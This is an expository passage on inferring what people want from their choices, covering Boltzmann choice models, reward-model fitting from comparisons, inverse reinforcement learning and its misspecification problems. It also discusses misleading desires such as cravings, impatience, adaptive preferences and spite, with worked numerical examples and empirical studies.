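Lowering β makes every choice weaker evidence by the same proportion, whatever the choice is about, to allow for random error. Changing β changes how large the difference seems, but the feed still seems better as long as β is positive, because no amount of random error would make someone choose the worse option most of the time.

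### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers who train a system on human comparisons use the same formula with rewards in place of utilities. They look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. To do this, they minimise a loss, a number that is larger the worse the predictions are. For one comparison, it is

loss = −ln(the probability the model gave to the option the person picked)

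and the total loss is the sum over all comparisons. Take 100 of the woman's evenings, on 73 of which she opened the feed. If the model scores the feed and the book equally, it gives every choice a probability of 0.5, and the total loss is 69.3. If it scores the feed higher by 1, the loss falls to 58.3, and if it scores the feed higher by 2, the loss rises again to 66.7. The best difference is almost exactly 1, because the model then predicts the feed as often as she really opened it.

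In practice the reward model is a neural network, so it can also score outputs that nobody has compared. Training adjusts it in small steps. Each comparison raises the score of the chosen output and lowers the score of the other, and the change is larger if the model had given the chosen output a low probability of being chosen.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Paid raters watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one. The model added up the predicted reward over each clip and compared the totals. If a rater called the clips equal, the comparison counted half for each. If she said she couldn't tell, the researchers left the comparison out.

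They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. The Boltzmann model alone does not include this constant error rate. If one clip is better by 10, the model gives a choice of the other clip a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake produces a loss of 10 and can distort the fit. With the assumption of random answers, no choice has a probability below 5%, and no loss exceeds 3.

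If we make the same assumption about the woman with the feed, 10 of her 100 evenings are random, and she opens the feed on 5 of them. That leaves 68 evenings with the feed and 22 with the book, and the inferred difference rises from 1 to 1.13. Random choices are as likely to favour the book as the feed, so allowing for them makes the feed look slightly better.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

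Most actions matter partly for what they lead to, so inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer what someone wants from a whole course of action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward for each situation and action and looks for a policy, or rule for acting, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from the policy to the reward.

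The learner again needs a choice model. It might assume that the person always acts optimally, or that she follows the Boltzmann formula with the utility of an action replaced by

reward now + γ × (value of the situation it leads to)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts relative to the current one. In a third common model, she balances reward against keeping her actions varied.

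Suppose the learner is told that the feed is better than the book by 3 while she is using it but keeps her up late, and it has to estimate how much she minds being tired the next day. She still opens the feed on 73% of evenings, so with β = 1 the overall difference must be 1. If she minds the tiredness by t, then 3 − γt = 1. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 gets t = 2.2. But if she gives tomorrow half weight when she decides (γ = 0.5), t is 4. With t = 4 and γ = 0.9, the book would be better by 0.6, but the learner concludes that the feed is better for her because it assumes she is more patient than she is.

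Some errors in inferring rewards are harmless. If someone paid you 5 for entering a room and charged you 5 for leaving it, the rewards would change but your best plan would not, provided you had to leave eventually. A learner can't use choices to tell apart rewards that differ only in this sort of way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that if the Boltzmann model is exactly right, every reward function that fits a person's policy ranks all possible policies in the same order as her true one. So a learner with the right choice model and enough data would learn everything it needed to act on her behalf in that environment.

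They also distinguish two reasons for inferring rewards. One is to get a robot to imitate skilled behaviour, such as an expert's driving. This doesn't require knowing what the driver really wanted, as long as the inferred reward produces good driving. The other is to learn what a person desires, which does require the true reward, and a reward that predicts the person's behaviour perfectly may still be the wrong one.

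### Three women with the same evenings

Mia, Nora and Olga each open the feed on 73% of evenings.

| | Feed compared with book | How she chooses | Predicted share of evenings with the feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mia | Better by 1 | Boltzmann model, β = 1 | 73% |
| Nora | Worse by 1 | The same, but a buzz from her phone adds 2 to the feed | 73% |
| Olga | Worse by 1 | Tends to pick the worse option, β = −1 | 73% |

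A learner that sees only the choices cannot tell whether it is watching Mia or Nora. More evenings would shrink the standard error of its estimate, from about 0.23 after 100 to about 0.002 after a million, but if the woman is Nora, an estimate of 1 is still wrong by 2. A helpful assistant should leave Mia's feed alone and might offer to silence Nora's phone.

We could test this by keeping the phone in a drawer. Mia should still choose the feed on 73% of evenings, while Nora should choose it on only 27%. Suppose the share falls to 27%. The woman may be Nora, or a buzz may mean that a friend has written, so that the feed really is better by 1 on evenings when the phone buzzes and worse by 1 when it doesn't. To rule out the second explanation, the learner has to assume that a buzz doesn't change how good the feed is, or find out what the buzzes are about.

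Nora's case also shows that "utility" can mean either desire or value. If the buzz makes her crave the feed, as cues do on Berridge's account of wanting, then the learner is right that she wants the feed more and wrong only about whether it is good for her. If the buzz instead sets off a habit and she opens the app without wanting to, the record is the same, but the learner is wrong about her desires too.

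### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't dismiss Olga as absurd and simply prefer the simplest explanation.

They divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into actions. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. They suppose that the learner already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. So a system that assumes nothing about the planner cannot rule out serious mistakes. For any policy it adopts, there is a possible reward function on which the policy falls short of the best result by at least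 half the largest shortfall that any policy could have on any reward function.

Learners in other fields face similar problems and usually escape them by favouring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three very short explanations fit any behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and simply acts as she does.
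- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always does what she wants.
- She wants to *avoid* exactly what she does at each moment, and always does what she least wants.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Each of these three adds only a few lines to that description, so each is close to the shortest possible. We can also reverse both parts of any sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite of what we thought and picks the options that satisfy that desire least. Reversing a woman like Mia in this way gives us Olga. The reversal adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity gives us barely any reason to reject it.

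Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation we would endorse is *more* complex than these, because it has to describe our biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, a learner that prefers simple explanations is less likely to choose the right one. Nora's explanation includes a buzz that Mia's doesn't need, so such a learner would choose Mia's even if the woman were Nora. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, whereas they have proofs for the earlier parts. Those proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always design a language in which the right explanation is very short.

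People guess each other's desires all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone can't supply them. Asking Nora what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. If she says she would rather have read her book, we have to assume she means it and knows what she wants. That assumption is usually sensible, but the learner couldn't have derived it from her behaviour.

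They compare their result to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, since what Nora wants is a fact about her, and the assumption a learner needs to discover it could be a factual one about how minds work. For instance, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. That makes Olga very unlikely, because she would be putting effort into getting what she doesn't want. Brain measurements might also show whether the buzz affects what Nora wants or only what she does. Even then, the learner would have to infer what is good for her from what she wants.

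### How wrong can a choice model be?

Researchers disagree about whether small errors in a choice model produce only small errors in the inferred reward. If they do, developers can improve their models gradually and expect better results.

Simulations suggest that a learner's model of how people choose matters a great deal. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that correctly modeled the kind of mistakes a simulated person made with learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference much more than the mistakes themselves did, and some mistakes even made the person's wants easier to infer. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she saw both infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good.

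A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because she has no real way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the worst cases, the robot interprets a person's choice as the worst possible feedback for her true reward, and so moves towards the opposite of what she wants. Some wrong assumptions about the options do much less harm than others, so a designer who can't avoid error may be able to choose a safer kind.

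Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, there is a possible driver who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, but from whom the learner will infer a badly wrong reward. This driver departs from the model's predictions only at the exact angles in the record. Those angles are a tiny part of everything she might do, so the model is nearly right about her overall, but they are all the learner has seen. Hong and colleagues think such a driver is contrived and unlikely to exist.

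For the second result, they assume that the probabilities of a person's choices depend on her rewards in a well-behaved way, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding to someone who already prefers it to vanilla never makes her switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the choice model

where c is a constant that measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the error in the choice model is the average divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities. If a better model halves this divergence, the upper limit on the error in the reward halves too. The assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, but in simulated grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, including tests with human data, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

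Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Suppose the book is really worth 0.01 and the feed 0, but the learner infers 0 for the book and 0.01 for the feed. Its numbers are almost right, but it ranks the options backwards. If it instead inferred 100 for the book and 0 for the feed, its numbers would be far off, but it would still recommend the right option. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also drop the assumptions that only one reward fits the data best and that choices are log-concave. They conclude that very mild errors in the choice model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

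The two papers are compatible. Hong and colleagues describe conditions under which small errors stay small, and Skalse and Abate show that we can't count on this in general. Neither paper shows how wrong the usual models are about real people, and in some cases the errors are large. Given Nora's true utilities, the Boltzmann model would predict that she opens the feed on 27% of evenings, but she opens it on 73%. The learner adjusts the utilities until the predictions fit, which hides the error.

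More recent work describes how a small error can become a disaster in an ordinary way, when a learner mistakes a means for an end, as happened with the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Van Roy's 2025 lecture notes present a theorem about this from his 2026 paper with Henrik Marklund and A. Infanger. To illustrate the theorem, suppose a treasure hunter waits 100 days on average for a boat, spends one unpleasant day climbing a ladder (worth −1), spends the next day at a treasure worth 50, and then goes back to waiting. She earns 49 every 102 days on average, or about 0.48 a day.

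Suppose a learner infers that a day on the ladder is worth 1 instead of −1, and gets everything else right. Under its inferred rewards, the full trip earns 51 every 102 days, or 0.5 a day, while staying on the ladder earns 1 a day. A system trained on these rewards would stay on the ladder forever and earn −1 a day under the true rewards, which is the worst possible result. By the theorem, this will happen however slightly the learner mixes up means and ends, if the treasure is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. Like Hong and colleagues' discouraging result, the theorem shows only what can go wrong, but it relies on a common kind of mistake rather than a contrived driver. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a choice model that also counts the value of the situation in which each clip ends, so that the learner can separate the ladder from the treasure.

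Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, point out that many biases in data about people do not shrink as the sample grows. For example, some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and some favour the first or last item on a list. Developers can cancel a preference for the first answer by varying the order, but they cannot cancel a bias they don't know about. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that, where possible, developers should train systems on explicit principles rather than on observed behaviour. This avoids inferring desires from choices, but someone still has to judge which principles are good.

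### What a paid rater's comparison expresses

The choice model assumes that a person wants something and that her choices depend on it. This describes a woman choosing between her phone and a book more naturally than it describes a paid rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question.

Christiano and colleagues told their raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and told them what counted as better. In one task using the racing game Enduro, better meant passing as many cars as possible. In another, it meant staying level with the other cars. A rater who did both tasks could make opposite choices between the same two clips without any change in what she wanted, because her choices would reflect the instructions.

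Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters usually judge whether something is good *of its kind*, such as a helpful answer or a harmless one, rather than report what they would want as users. Someone can judge that a knife is good without wanting a knife. On this view, training on comparisons teaches a system a standard, which shouldn't be described as anybody's "true reward function". This seems right where raters have detailed instructions. Where developers simply ask a rater which answer she likes better, her choice may express a desire or, as Ghafouri and colleagues found, no settled opinion.

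If raters are making judgments, Oddie's theory does not directly support trusting them. He claims that *desires* are appearances of value, and a rater can judge one answer more helpful without wanting the stranger to receive it. Her judgment is a belief, and Oddie thinks that beliefs about value need support from something else. She may have formed the belief because one answer struck her as clearer, but that would only make it seem good as an answer. An answer can be good in that sense even if it is bad that anyone receives it, as with clear instructions for making a poison.

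Railton's theory gives even less support. Christiano's raters made hundreds or thousands of comparisons, at three to five seconds each, so they had plenty of practice. Before rating an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. But a rater who compares medical advice doesn't take the advice or find out what happened to the person who did. The consequences she experiences are mostly her pay and her employer's comments on her work. If experience corrects her judgments, it will bring them closer to what her employer approves of, which may not be what helps the person who takes the advice.

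One advantage of treating comparisons as judgments is that we can sometimes check them. If the standard is how far a simulated robot moves to the right, anyone can measure the distance. A rater who has confused the two keys behaves like Olga and consistently picks the worse clip, but we can detect her mistake by asking a few questions with known answers. This test wouldn't work on Olga, because nobody has an independent list of what she wants. It also wouldn't work for many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job.

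Users who compare answers to their own questions fit both philosophers' theories better. A man who asks for a recipe wants a good dinner and finds out that evening whether he got one, so his later choices between recipes should be fairly good evidence of what suits him. If he asks whether his business plan is sound, he may not find out for years. Suppose he picks the more flattering of two answers 73% of the time. He may be like Mia, and better off with the encouragement, or like Nora, with flattery in place of the buzz.

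## Telling which desires mislead

To tell whether the man who picks the flattering answer is like Mia or like Nora, a learner needs to know why he wants flattery. The table lists six common sources of misleading desires and a sign that suggests each.

| Source | Effect on the evidence | A sign of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | Undercuts the desire, and the truth may also rebut it | The desire fades when the person learns the facts |
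| Craving or cue | Undercuts it | The desire comes and goes with hunger or a buzzing phone, while its object stays the same |
| Impatience | Undercuts it | The person chooses differently when the same options are a week away |
| Advertising or social pressure | Undercuts it | The desire depends on glamour rather than facts, or the person wishes that nobody had the thing |
| Adaptation to deprivation | Undercuts the *lack* of a desire | The desire appears once the person could satisfy it |
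| Spite | Can reverse it | The desire disappears if the other person would not mind |

### Mistaken beliefs

A man wants to buy a cottage by a river because the seller told him that the river never floods. If he finds out that the seller knew nothing about the river, his desire is no longer much evidence that the cottage would suit him. If he also learns that the river flooded in three of the last five winters, he has evidence that the cottage would not suit him, which is a rebutting defeater. A single discovery often both weakens a desire as evidence and counts against the thing desired, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him.

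In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist James Mirrlees thinks economists should correct people's ideas of their own well-being for obvious errors of foresight or memory. He would also allow for people misjudging some of their experiences, for instance by giving too little weight to future ones, provided the correction has an empirical basis.

If a desire persists after the person learns the relevant facts, we should restore some of its weight as evidence of value. If the man comes to believe that the cottage floods and still wants it, he probably likes something else about it, such as the view.

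### Snacks for now and for next week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, separated the effects of hunger and impatience by offering free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either a healthy one (an apple or banana) or an unhealthy one (a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts). Some people chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. The researchers also varied which of these two times they would return. When they returned, they let everyone choose again, without mentioning the first choice.

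Among people who were due to get a snack after lunch, when they would be full, 26% of those who chose it after lunch picked something unhealthy, compared with 44% of those who chose it in the late afternoon. The late-afternoon group's hunger while choosing had no bearing on how good the snack would be for them, so it made their choices less reliable evidence. Expecting to be hungry when eating, however, is a sensible reason to want more calories, and people who chose after lunch picked more unhealthy snacks if they expected this. A learner that discounted every desire influenced by hunger would therefore discard some useful evidence.

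Impatience had a larger effect. When the snacks arrived, about seven in ten people who had asked for fruit switched to something unhealthy, and only about one in twenty switched the other way, which is more lopsided than random mistakes would be.

Read and van Leeuwen explain this by supposing that people give everything after the present moment a reduced weight. In a version of their example, the weight is one half, fruit is worth 25 at first and 200 later, and chocolate is worth 100 at first and 100 later. On the day:

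fruit = 25 + ½ × 200 = 125, chocolate = 100 + ½ × 100 = 150

A week ahead, everything is in the future:

fruit = ½ × (25 + 200) = 112.5, chocolate = ½ × (100 + 100) = 100

In this example the earlier choice is accurate, since fruit is worth 225 in total and chocolate 200. In real cases, a switch shows only that the two choices conflict. People who choose a week ahead may forget how good chocolate is to someone who is hungry. The experiment is evidence that this is not the full explanation, because people who were hungry on both occasions also chose more chocolate on the day (about 92%, against 78% a week earlier). They could tell how much they would want it from how much they wanted it already. People choosing ahead may also have asked for fruit to impress the stranger offering it, and the experiment does not rule this out.

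### What holds people's attention

Anger can act as a cue, much as a buzzing phone does. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to retweet them, reply to them or linger on them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the algorithm's selections with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then viewed these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

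Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones, and found the people who wrote them much angrier. If anger makes people stop and look whether or not they are glad to have seen a tweet, their attention is poor evidence that they value political tweets. It may still be decent evidence about tweets on other subjects.

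Asking people what they want can introduce a different bias. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, there was less anger and hostility, almost entirely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets to rank for each user, so they could not tell whether people would have welcomed politer tweets from opponents.

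People also sometimes pay to restrict themselves, which is harder to explain as a wish to look good. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 and published in 2022. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also use it to set daily limits, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

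These limits probably addressed only part of the problem, because they help only people who foresee it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports evidence that people are partly unaware of their lack of self-control. Habit increases the effect of poor self-control. Participants paid to cut down for three weeks were still using social media 12 minutes a day less six weeks after the payments stopped, so current use depends partly on past use. Using a model that combines these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would use social media 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems.

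The 31% figure depends on the model, and the participants had all answered advertisements on Facebook. It is also an average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a learner that subtracted 31% from everyone's use would be wrong about most of them.

Overuse also does not show that people would be better off without social media. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, but they cite estimates that a single platform gives its users at least $50 billion of value.

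### Wanting what everyone else has

Researchers usually estimate what a platform is worth to its users by asking how much they would have to be paid to leave while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, think this overstates the value if people stay mainly to avoid missing out. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake.

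| Who would leave | TikTok users | Instagram users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the student | Want $55 to agree | Want $47 to agree |
| The student, with other participating students asked to leave too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students, including the student | Would *pay* $24 | Would *pay* $6 |

These are averages. In the last case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have preferred the platform to go.

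If we take the TikTok averages at face value, a user is $24 worse off than she would be if nobody around her had TikTok. If she left alone, she would be $79 worse off than in that same scenario, so staying is worth $55 to her. Her desire to stay is good evidence that staying is better for her than leaving by herself, and it misleads only an observer who concludes that she is glad TikTok exists.

When the researchers asked about map apps, only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without them, which suggests that the students didn't just dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. The study was weaker in another respect. The researchers promised to switch off everyone's accounts only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, which many students must have doubted. The researchers' earlier paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*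 (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), reports that students who thought this target was more likely to be met valued the platform's existence even less, so the doubts probably didn't produce the result. College students may still feel more pressure to join in than older people do.

Companies can create this sort of pressure. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without iPhones, which may increase iPhone sales by making it embarrassing not to have one. Some advertising works by association, like the photographs of watches that Railton discusses, and some informs people. A man who is losing his hearing may want a hearing aid because he learned from an advertisement that small ones exist. If he would want it just as much after reading the same facts in a dull leaflet, the advertisement is no reason to discount his desire.

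### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that he doesn't want them. In his essay for Sen and Williams, the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox to introduce *adaptive preferences*, which people form when they unintentionally adjust what they want to what they can get.

Adaptation mostly affects what we can learn from people not wanting something. Under the figures used earlier, people want a good option with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so the probabilities of not wanting it are 0.2 and 0.6. Learning that someone does not want the option therefore lowers the probability that it is good from 0.5 to 0.25. But suppose the option is out of reach, and only one person in ten wants it, whether or not it is good. The probability of not wanting it is then 0.9 in both cases, so not wanting it is no evidence of whether it is good.

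Elster distinguishes adaptation from wishful thinking, which changes a person's beliefs rather than his preferences. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is adaptation. People can also deliberately learn to like what they have. Elster thinks this usually means finding more to like in it, whereas adaptation usually means finding fault with what they can't have. Adaptation also tends to go too far, leaving people wanting less than they could get.

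The economist Amartya Sen worried about what this means for measuring the welfare of the very poor. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty of the widows did. It is hard to believe the widows were so much healthier. Their answers were reports rather than desires, but someone who does not think she is ill is unlikely to want a doctor. Sen and Williams make a similar point about freedom, which people under a brutal regime may not have the courage to desire.

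Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They seem not to have been angry about this until a government programme taught them about their situation, and then they began to demand better. As well as considering how their earlier contentment arose, Nussbaum compares people's lives with a list of things that everyone should be able to have, such as good health and safety from violence. The list provides rebutting evidence, which is evidence that the women's lives were going badly even though they were content, but the list itself has to be defended.

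Without such a list, a learner could look for the signs of adaptation that Elster describes. The first is that the preference reverses when the situation does. Suppose a farm labourer would rather stay in the countryside than take a better-paid job in the city, but after he moves he prefers the city. If he still prefers the city after going back, he probably learned something about it by living there. If he comes to prefer the countryside again, he was just getting used to wherever he was, and we can't learn much from either preference. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since addiction can also change preferences permanently.

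His second sign is freedom to do otherwise. If a woman wants to stay at home with her children and knows that she could go out to work, a lack of alternatives can't be what made her want this, though something else might have. Elster adds that someone who wants many things she can't have probably doesn't generally adapt her desires to her options, so we have more reason to trust her other desires.

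The second sign can change how we interpret discontent. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War found more frustration about promotion in the branches where it was more common. The better odds may have made soldiers expect too much, but Elster suggests instead that once promotion became a real possibility, they stopped persuading themselves that they didn't want it. If so, their complaints were better evidence of what promotion was worth than the contentment of soldiers who had no hope of it.

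In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that outsiders are often too quick to call a preference adaptive. Suppose a woman gives her husband most of the food and says she wants it that way. If the family lives on his wages, and he will leave if he goes hungry, she may have made the best choice she could, even though an observer might think she has come to believe she deserves less. Khader thinks many supposedly adaptive preferences are trade-offs like this one, in which people give up one part of a good life to protect another, often knowing exactly what they are giving up.

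In that case nothing has distorted the woman's judgement, and an observer who thinks she doesn't want more food has misread her choice. An observer could test this by seeing what she does when there is plenty for everyone. If she immediately eats as much as her husband, she wanted the food all along, but if she doesn't, she may have adapted. Khader agrees that some preferences deserve suspicion, particularly those that formed in bad conditions, damage a person's basic well-being, and would probably change if her conditions improved. But she thinks outsiders who suspect a preference should discuss it with the person who has it rather than decide for her.

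### Spite

The economist John Harsanyi, in another essay in Sen and Williams's collection, defends a utilitarian morality based on people's preferences, but he corrects those preferences in two ways. First, he replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Then he excludes antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another.

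Harsanyi's first correction can be understood as discounting evidence, because it removes the effects of ignorance and excitement. His second overrules some preferences that pass this test. Harsanyi gives no weight to a sadist's wish to hurt someone, however calm and well informed the sadist is and however much he would enjoy it.

Someone who uses desires as evidence should keep these corrections separate. Suppose a man wants his neighbour's roses to die because the neighbour loves them. His desire is strong evidence that the roses matter to the neighbour, and it may be evidence that their death would please him, but it is bad evidence that their death would be good. A learner that deleted the desire from its records would lose this information. It could instead use the desire to estimate what is good for the man and for his neighbour, and still refuse to help kill the roses.

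It can be hard to tell whether a desire is spiteful. In some laboratory games, people pay to destroy a stranger's money and gain nothing by it. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes this from paying to punish someone who has violated a social norm, although in both cases we see a person paying to make someone else poorer. To separate them, we could check whether people still pay when the stranger has done nothing wrong. Outside the laboratory, people disagree about what counts as wrong. A worker who wants her manager to lose his bonus may be envious, or she may be right that he didn't earn it. Harsanyi acknowledges this problem, saying that the philosopher Leonard Nelson wanted to disregard all illegitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for them, and that a satisfactory one would be a major step forward.

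The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that social evaluation should instead ignore any concern for others, malicious or kind, that does not affect the welfare of the person who has it. This is reasonable if we only want to know what is good for that person, but a mistake if, like Oddie, we want to know what is valuable in general. Tammy's wish for the takahe to survive is evidence about the takahe's value, whether or not its survival affects her welfare.

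### Discounting by origin and by object

We discount some of these desires because of how they arose, and others because of what they are desires *for*. We can give less weight to a chocolate purchase because the buyer was hungry, whatever we think of chocolate, but to set aside a wish to kill the roses, we need an opinion about killing roses.

Discounting a desire because of its origin is defensible if the person would probably have had the desire whether or not its object was good. It isn't enough that we can explain the desire without mentioning reasons, since every desire has causes in the brain, and the hunger that people expected at snack time was a good guide to what they would need. We should apply the same standard to desires we approve of. If we discount a wish for crisps because it came from a clever advertisement, we should also discount a wish for broccoli that came from an equally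 clever one.

We can defensibly discount a desire because of what it is a desire for in two cases. The first is when we have independent evidence that its object is bad, as with smoking. We should then weigh that evidence against the desire rather than ignore the desire. The second is when satisfying the desire would wrong someone. Sen and Williams imagine a man who does not want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that a particular woman not read it. What she reads is none of his business, so we can give his second desire less weight than his first, even though the second is stronger. This is a moral decision, and we can make it without claiming that anything has distorted his desire.

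People who disapprove of a desire are often tempted to call it misleading without good evidence. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that when disabled people say they are happy with their lives, others too readily call this an adaptive preference. They wouldn't say the same of someone who had adjusted to being short. Unless they have evidence that disabled people's contentment is unreliable, they are relying on their own view that disability is bad to dismiss evidence against that view.

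This mistake can prevent a learner from ever correcting itself. Suppose it starts 80% confident that some activity is bad, then finds that five people independently want to do it. If each desire doubles the odds that the activity is good, the odds go from 1:4 to 32:4, and the probability from 0.2 to 0.89. But if the learner reasons that anyone who wants to do it must have a craving, because the activity is probably bad, then no desire changes the odds, and the probability stays at 0.2 however many people it hears from. To avoid this, the learner has to look for signs of craving that would count whatever the activity was, such as a desire that vanishes after lunch.

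Harsanyi's first correction carries a similar risk, because someone has to decide which states of mind are good ones for choosing. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that excluding choices that seem to result from rashness or strong excitement makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. A woman who leaves a dull marriage while strongly excited may be choosing rashly, or she may be seeing her situation clearly for the first time. If her relatives decide which, they will probably judge her state of mind by whether they agree with her choice.

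Even if we are right to discount someone's desire for crisps or her phone, we aren't entitled to take them away. Allcott and colleagues let participants set their own limits on phone use, or set none, so nobody else had to decide which of their desires were misleading.

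## Discounting misleading desires in a learner

Suppose a woman chooses her social-media feed over a book on 73% of evenings, but only 27% of the time when she has to choose a day ahead. Fitting the Boltzmann model with β = 1 to her evening choices gives the feed a value 1 higher than the book's, while fitting it to her planned choices gives the book a value 1 higher than the feed's. A learner that knows about cues and impatience has reason to discount the evening choices, but it still has to work out by how much.

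### Explaining away a feeling

John Wentworth and David Lorell give an example of discounting in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. A man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them, so he thinks they are good. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae. He pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Someone else tells him that they are very healthy, and his opinion rises again because he already values health. Finally, he realizes that he is automatically averse to putting insects in his mouth, so his disgust is weaker evidence about this particular food. He partly reverses his earlier downgrade, though he may still feel disgusted.

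Statisticians call this explaining away. When either of two causes could have produced something, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one new dish in five would be bad for the man, and that a dish disgusts him with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.1 if it is fine. His disgust then raises the probability that the dish is bad from 0.20 to 0.67. Now he remembers his aversion, which would disgust him nine times out of ten by itself. Given the aversion, the probability of disgust is 0.98 if the dish is bad and 0.91 if it is fine, so the probability that the dish is bad drops to 0.21.

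The aversion is an undercutting defeater, because it removes most of the man's reason to think escamoles are bad without giving him any reason to think they are good. It does this only because it is indiscriminate. If the insects that disgusted him most were also the most likely to make him ill, his disgust would still be informative after he had traced it to an aversion to insects.

Disgust also spoils a meal, whatever it shows about the food. If the man will never get over it, escamoles may be a poor dinner for him. A learner planning his dinner should therefore account for his disgust when predicting how the evening would go, even though it should no longer treat the disgust as evidence about the dish.

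### Treating the error as noise

The simplest way to discount the woman's evening choices is to lower β for them, keep it at 1 for the planned choices, and find the single difference in value between feed and book that best fits both sets. With 100 choices of each kind and β = 1 throughout, the two sets cancel out and the learner infers no difference. Lowering β for the evenings moves the estimate towards the planned choices, which the designer trusts more. The book comes out better by 0.37 when β for the evenings is 0.5, and by 0.87 when it is 0.1.

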